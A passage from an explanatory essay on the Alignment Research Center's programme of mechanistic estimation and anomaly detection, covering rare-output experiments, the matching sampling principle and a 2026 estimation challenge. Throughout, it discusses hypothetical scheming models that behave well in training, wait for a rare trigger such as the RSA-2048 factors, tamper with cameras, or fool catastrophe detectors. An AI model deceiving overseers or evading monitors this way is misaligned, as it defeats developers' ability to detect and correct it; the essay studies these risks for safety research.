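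That gives ARC a principled way to reject the dangerous axiom, but the rule is about training data. Matolcsi had pointed out that a model might wait for a signal before attempting a coup. To estimate the risk, ARC would need to know how often the signal will occur in deployment, which it may not be able to learn from the training data. He thought ARC might have to use the model's own expectations about deployment.

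Winer treats the model and the data differently. Nobody can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice, so ARC has to measure this from data. He considers this safe because gradient descent has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped nature that way. In his simplest example, the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean. ARC would estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the network's average output from the network's structure.

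The gain can be large for rare events. Suppose the inputs have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network fails only on inputs above 4, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. A thousand samples would probably contain no failures, but they would be enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.03. Calculating the failure rate from that estimate typically gives an error of about 13%.

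The method works here because the distribution is known to be normal. If extreme inputs are more common than a normal distribution allows, the estimate could be far too low, and a thousand samples might not show the error. Winer says ARC probably needs prior assumptions about where the data come from. It isn't obvious what those assumptions should be for human text. ARC has spent very little time on the problem, though Winer thinks it has become "a series of bounded technical questions".

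Matolcsi had also asked how an explanation could cover behaviour that depends on outside tools, such as a Python interpreter or a search engine. Christiano would treat a tool's reliability as another fact about the environment and learn it from data.

Explanations that depend on someone's goals are harder. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job, which is all anyone needs to know. If an AI is guarding a diamond, the equivalent explanation for why the cameras show the diamond is that the AI is competent and wants them to show it. That explanation is equally true if the AI steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras.

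Christiano agrees that if the AI builds another AI to do the job, nobody can be sure the new one is aligned, including the AI that built it. He says ARC aims to align systems of the current kind and does not promise that their successors will be aligned.

Christiano acknowledges that the new plan is more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps, which are a long way from complete. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He added that if ARC fails on purely computational systems, it can no longer blame empirical regularities. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

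### What counts as the usual reason

Matolcsi's other main criticism was of mechanistic anomaly detection. He doubts that anyone can define an "unusual" reason so that it covers a thief tampering with the cameras but leaves out harmless surprises. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but no example in the training data involved nanobots, so it's hard to say whether the diamond stayed there for the usual reason.

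ARC agreed that cases like this would cause false alarms. Matolcsi's colleagues expected them only in outlandish situations, but he thought an unfamiliar drill might be enough to trigger one. He conceded that the disagreement was hard to state precisely because nobody had an algorithm to test.

As a remedy, ARC proposed looking for signs specific to tampering. Removing half of an honest AI's actions may let the diamond be stolen, but the cameras will still agree with each other. If an AI tampered with two cameras, removing half its actions may leave one showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. ARC could use a powerful predictor to estimate what the cameras would show after various subsets of the AI's actions, and look for contradictions.

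Matolcsi liked the idea but found several gaps in it. Fifty actions have about 10¹⁵ subsets, although he thought an efficient search could probably handle them. An AI that hires people to tamper may leave no contradictions, because removing half of the hiring process might mean that nobody turns up. If the robber is tampering, an honest AI that defends both cameras will look guilty, because removing half of its defence leaves one camera under the robber's control. ARC had no solution to this last problem. Matolcsi also never saw why heuristic explanations would be especially useful for the test.

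A scheming model creates the opposite risk, a missed alarm. If it behaves well in training and later betrays its developers, it may do both for the same reason, to gain power. Defining the usual reason narrowly would catch the betrayal but also flag many harmless novelties, while defining it broadly might miss the betrayal. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, which would make betrayal part of the normal pattern.

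In another footnote to *ARC progress update*, Neyman describes a plan that avoids part of this objection. It is for cases where a model is smart enough to fool its catastrophe detector. Developers would first make the detector robust enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately thinking about how. They would then find an explanation for why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, and an anomaly detector would flag cases where it reports none for some other reason. Finally, they would train the model to act so that the detector reports no catastrophe for the usual reason.

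The explanation here is of the detector's verdict, not the model's motive. A scheming model may want power in every case, but deceiving the detector and behaving well produce an all-clear in different ways. This difference helps only if the model never fooled the detector while developers were collecting normal examples. Explaining the verdict does not address false alarms and may make them more harmful. If the nanobot defence produces an all-clear in an unfamiliar way, training would teach the AI not to use it.

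Neyman says the footnote leaves many details unexplained. He does not appear to have answered Matolcsi directly, either there or in his public comments.

ARC used to be more confident about this part of the plan. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC expected significant progress within six months on checking whether a behaviour happened for the reasons a given explanation describes. Winer now says he can't begin to describe how anomaly detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

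Christiano's comments on *Returning to ARC* suggest that in many cases developers may not need to define the usual reason. If a chess program stops trying to win, the estimator's estimate of its chance of winning should fall, even though the estimator will not report that the program has stopped trying. Developers could likewise ask how likely it is that an investigation of some incident would find something terribly wrong, and the estimate should jump when a model starts to take over. This fails if the takeover is hidden too well for an investigation to find. Developers would then have to ask about the diamond itself rather than what anyone would observe, and Christiano says his ideas for doing that are "far from a complete story".

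## Do the methods beat sampling and ordinary interpretability?

Even if a network has a good explanation, there may be easier ways to learn what it will do. Developers can run it on random inputs, search for inputs that make it misbehave, or look inside it for parts that people can understand. An early test comparing an ARC-style method with the first two approaches gave a discouraging result.

### Estimating rare outputs

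In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token as its next output. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words, choosing each token independently.

To find the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They then selected up to 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs. In that many runs, simple sampling would usually not produce the token even once.

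Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the target token likely, sample mostly from those, and reweight the results to correct for the bias. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together make the target likely.

Quadratic logit decomposition is the method closest to ARC's programme. It runs the model on random inputs, records the activations just before the output, and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that would produce the target token. A simpler baseline, Gaussian logit difference, fits a normal distribution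 to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true rate p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant guess stands in for simple sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
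|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, token combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition at every model size. The decomposition's lead over the constant guess shrank from about 0.8 in one-layer models to under 0.5 in four-layer models. Extra samples helped it only up to a point, and even then it did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that the presumption of independence was the weak point, because the two parts of the activations were not independent enough.

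Matolcsi likes the paper, but writes in *Low Probability Estimation* that it "ultimately presents a negative result for our methods." This describes the experiment fairly. The result is weaker evidence about ARC's full plan, because quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last activations and relies on samples for the rest of the network, without an explanation of how the network works.

Wu and Hilton also had reason to look beyond importance sampling, which fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. In their example, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random puts the probability of that hash at 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also essentially adversarial training, in which developers can already find bad inputs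 and train on them.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that estimating low probabilities may be impossible for realistic behaviour. One example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". It could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he can't see how anyone would add up their probabilities.

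Another problem is that an explanation of the model may not show how often it misbehaves, because that also depends on what people write. Suppose an AI misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 samples. All three occur together about 8 times in a trillion if the properties are independent, but 2 times in 10,000 if they always occur together.

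ARC again replied that it only needs to know as much as the model does, and Matolcsi again found this unclear. On one reading, a scheming model estimates how often its signal to strike will appear, and developers would like to know that estimate. But he regards this as the familiar problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. The estimate would be in the model's reasoning on a single occasion, and he doesn't see how tracing whole distributions through the network would help extract it.

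A scheming model could also choose a signal that hardly ever appears in tests. In an example from Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that was far too hard to factor when Matolcsi wrote. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but a test using random primes of the right length would hit one about once in 10³⁰⁵ attempts. Even a perfect estimator would give a negligible risk, and training to reduce that estimate would probably leave the model's plan unchanged.

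Matolcsi says ARC accepts this objection and expects to need either a more sophisticated kind of estimation or mechanistic anomaly detection. In a footnote to his 2025 post on sampling, Neyman says developers will need test distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. For instance, "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" is a well-defined distribution, and an estimator that works from the network's structure might not need an example of such a prompt. ARC does not yet have a method that meets this requirement.

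### The matching sampling principle

Neyman acknowledges that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used to have no benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. His post *Competing with sampling*, which ARC published in 2025, proposes that an estimator should be at least as accurate as random sampling given the same amount of computation.

In the formal version, a network M has parameters θ and takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The estimator G receives θ, c, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and estimates the average of M(c, x) over x. The matching sampling principle is that every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of parameters has an explanation no longer than a constant times θ, such that for every ε:

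- G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what simple sampling achieves with 1/ε² samples. If ε = 0.01, that means 10,000 samples. For a network that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 1/4, so the typical error is 0.005.

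The context c prevents a trivial solution. Neyman's first version had no context, so the explanation could have been just the average output. A context of 100 random bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average. That is far too many to list, so the explanation has to describe something about the network that helps estimate most of them.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Winer describes a mechanistic estimate as one that never assumes unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a rough argument gives an average output of 0, and a hundred test runs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts the hundred known outputs and leaves its estimate for the others at 0. It can give 1 only if an explanation shows why the network always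 outputs 1.

That makes it harder for a model to pass by behaving well in tests, but the estimator also loses sampling's main advantage. Neyman expects explanations to make up for this because of the no-coincidence principle, which implies that if a circuit's average output is 0.49 when a simple argument predicts 0.5, and the gap is too large to be luck, something in the circuit must explain it.

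For example, only 10 of the circuit's 100 input bits might affect the output, with 49% of their 1,024 possible settings giving 1. Given an explanation that identifies those 10 bits, the estimator would check all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer. Simple sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish 49% from 50%. But with time for only 512 runs, the estimator would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why the general principle is only that the estimator will match sampling.

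Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare catastrophes. In Neyman's example, a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions, and knowing this structure reduces the runs needed from about 10¹⁸ to about three million. With three million runs, the principle allows an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹³. An estimator that always answered 0 would be off by only 10⁻¹⁸, so it would meet the bound while giving no information about the risk.

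Neyman hopes that a mechanistic estimator that can match sampling on every network would do far better on highly structured networks, including trained ones. The example shows how large the gain could be once someone has found the structure.

### A dispute about what counts as sampling

A commenter on the post objected to the phrase "random sampling". Neyman's benchmark was simple Monte Carlo, which draws inputs from the original distribution and averages the outputs. More sophisticated methods, such as importance sampling, are often much more accurate, and the commenter suggested that ARC's ideas might help improve them.

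Neyman replied that a mechanistic estimator should be able to beat any sampling method, because sophisticated sampling methods do better by exploiting structure that a mechanistic estimator can also exploit. He also sketched a proof, in which he treated any unbiased sampling algorithm as a new network whose input is the algorithm's random coin flips and whose average output is the quantity of interest. If the matching sampling principle holds for this network with ε = 1, a mechanistic estimator can estimate that average in the time the algorithm takes to run once, with a squared error no larger than the algorithm's.

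Neyman admitted the argument isn't quite rigorous. Under the principle, each architecture has an estimator, and every sampling algorithm creates a new architecture. So the proof may yield a different estimator for each algorithm, or even for each number of samples, but ARC wants one that works for all of them.

The commenter agreed that removing randomness is often a good idea, but thought Neyman should have emphasized that using structure helps whether or not the method samples. He proposed shortening Neyman's heading "Understanding structure helps outperform sampling" to "Understanding structure helps". The rare-output experiment supports his point, since the winning methods were samplers guided by the model's gradients.

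### Results on random networks

ARC's first successes were on random mathematical objects. One problem was to estimate how often a random direction in a high-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of every direction in a given random set. With 20 directions in the set, the answer averages about one in a million, but it varies with the set. Neyman reported an algorithm that competes with sampling on this problem in theory and in practice. ARC extended it to estimate the chance that a random logical formula is true and the permanent of a random matrix, and later published the general method for expectations of random products.

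These problems are very different from analyzing a trained network. The problem about directions is equivalent to finding how often a single random layer outputs only zeros. Nothing has been learned, so the estimator doesn't need to be given an explanation.

The strongest result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights on normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm starts with the known input distribution and calculates the approximate mean, covariance and higher-order correlations of each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

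For a fixed depth and a small enough target error ε, they prove that this takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons in each layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the advantage grows with width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was even larger for rare outputs.

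These figures are counts of arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's post about the paper, notes that the algorithms are often slower than sampling in running time because the researchers had not optimised them for hardware. The team also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

The post compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so ARC can handle the start of training and now needs a way to update the estimate after each training step. The current algorithm keeps only the simplest departures from a normal distribution, but in a trained network, specific complicated ones can matter much more, and an explanation would have to identify them. ARC expects this inductive step to be much harder. By late 2025 it had made partial progress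 on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second set of weights is trained.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC invited outsiders to improve on its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes for estimating the outputs of random networks from their weights. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, said that the existing methods break down as networks get deeper.

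The first phase of the challenge used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's relative error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of neurons per layer, and K is the highest order of correlation the method tracks. L/n is 1/64 for their four-layer networks and 1/8 for the challenge networks, so with K = 3 the bound is 512 times as high for the challenge.

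The first phase closed in August, before the organisers had announced results on held-out networks. On the public networks, sampling was ahead among the methods that participants had explained. According to jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the best documented entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs and saved computation by skipping neurons that rarely fire. (Two entries had far better scores that no published technique could explain, and the final rescoring removed them.)

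Team Puffi entered both a mechanistic estimator and a sampling method. The mechanistic estimator had 77% less error than ARC's third-order algorithm, but still 7.94 times the error of well-spaced sampling on the same networks. In scores adjusted for computation, where lower is better, the mechanistic entry got 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, plain random sampling about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the team's sampling entry 9.1 × 10⁻⁸.

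This doesn't contradict ARC's theorem, which holds depth fixed as width grows. But the matching sampling principle is supposed to cover every architecture, and ARC's post lists random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem. Until someone finds a mechanistic method that matches sampling on deep random networks, ARC's claim about trained networks rests mostly on the intuition behind the principle.

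The contest also supports the commenter's view, because knowledge of the network's structure was more useful there for improving sampling than for replacing it. Team Puffi's sampling entry used an analytical estimate of the first nine layers to correct its sampled average, which reduced the error by about 18%.

### Full explanations and partial ones

Neyman says ARC seeks a full understanding for algorithms, while nearly all other interpretability research seeks a partial understanding for people. This makes ARC's success easier to measure, because anyone can compare two estimates with the true average, but it is hard to say when people have understood a network well enough. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* welcomes the benchmark as an attempt to set a clear goal for mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, however, the researcher awestover finds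 it "pretty unclear" why solving ARC's problem would be so valuable.

Hilton expects a working framework to be useful even if ARC's full plan fails, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a possible use in training. Ordinary training may never sample a rare but disastrous event, so the model never learns to avoid it. Training on a mechanistic estimate could account for the event without sampling it, and might also catch a deceptive model that behaves well on every training input.

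Matolcsi thinks ARC's results should be judged by the standards of interpretability. By those standards, ARC has achieved little so far. Its main successes are with random networks, apart from its estimate of a small transformer's accuracy, which followed an explanation that people had already found. Random networks have learned nothing, so success with them can't show whether ARC's methods would reveal anything that interpretability researchers would miss in a trained model.

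Interpretability researchers have also had trouble explaining networks completely. On 3 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from full explanations to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey described the change in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was making progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text.

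Lindsey was setting priorities for Anthropic, not commenting on ARC. The team's difficulties are only indirect evidence about ARC's approach, since ARC's explanations don't have to make sense to people. But the announcement does show that ARC is competing with a method already in use. Anthropic uses these partial, readable accounts in monitors for its production systems, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. ARC hopes that full explanations would be more reliable, but it has no estimator for a trained language model to test against those monitors.
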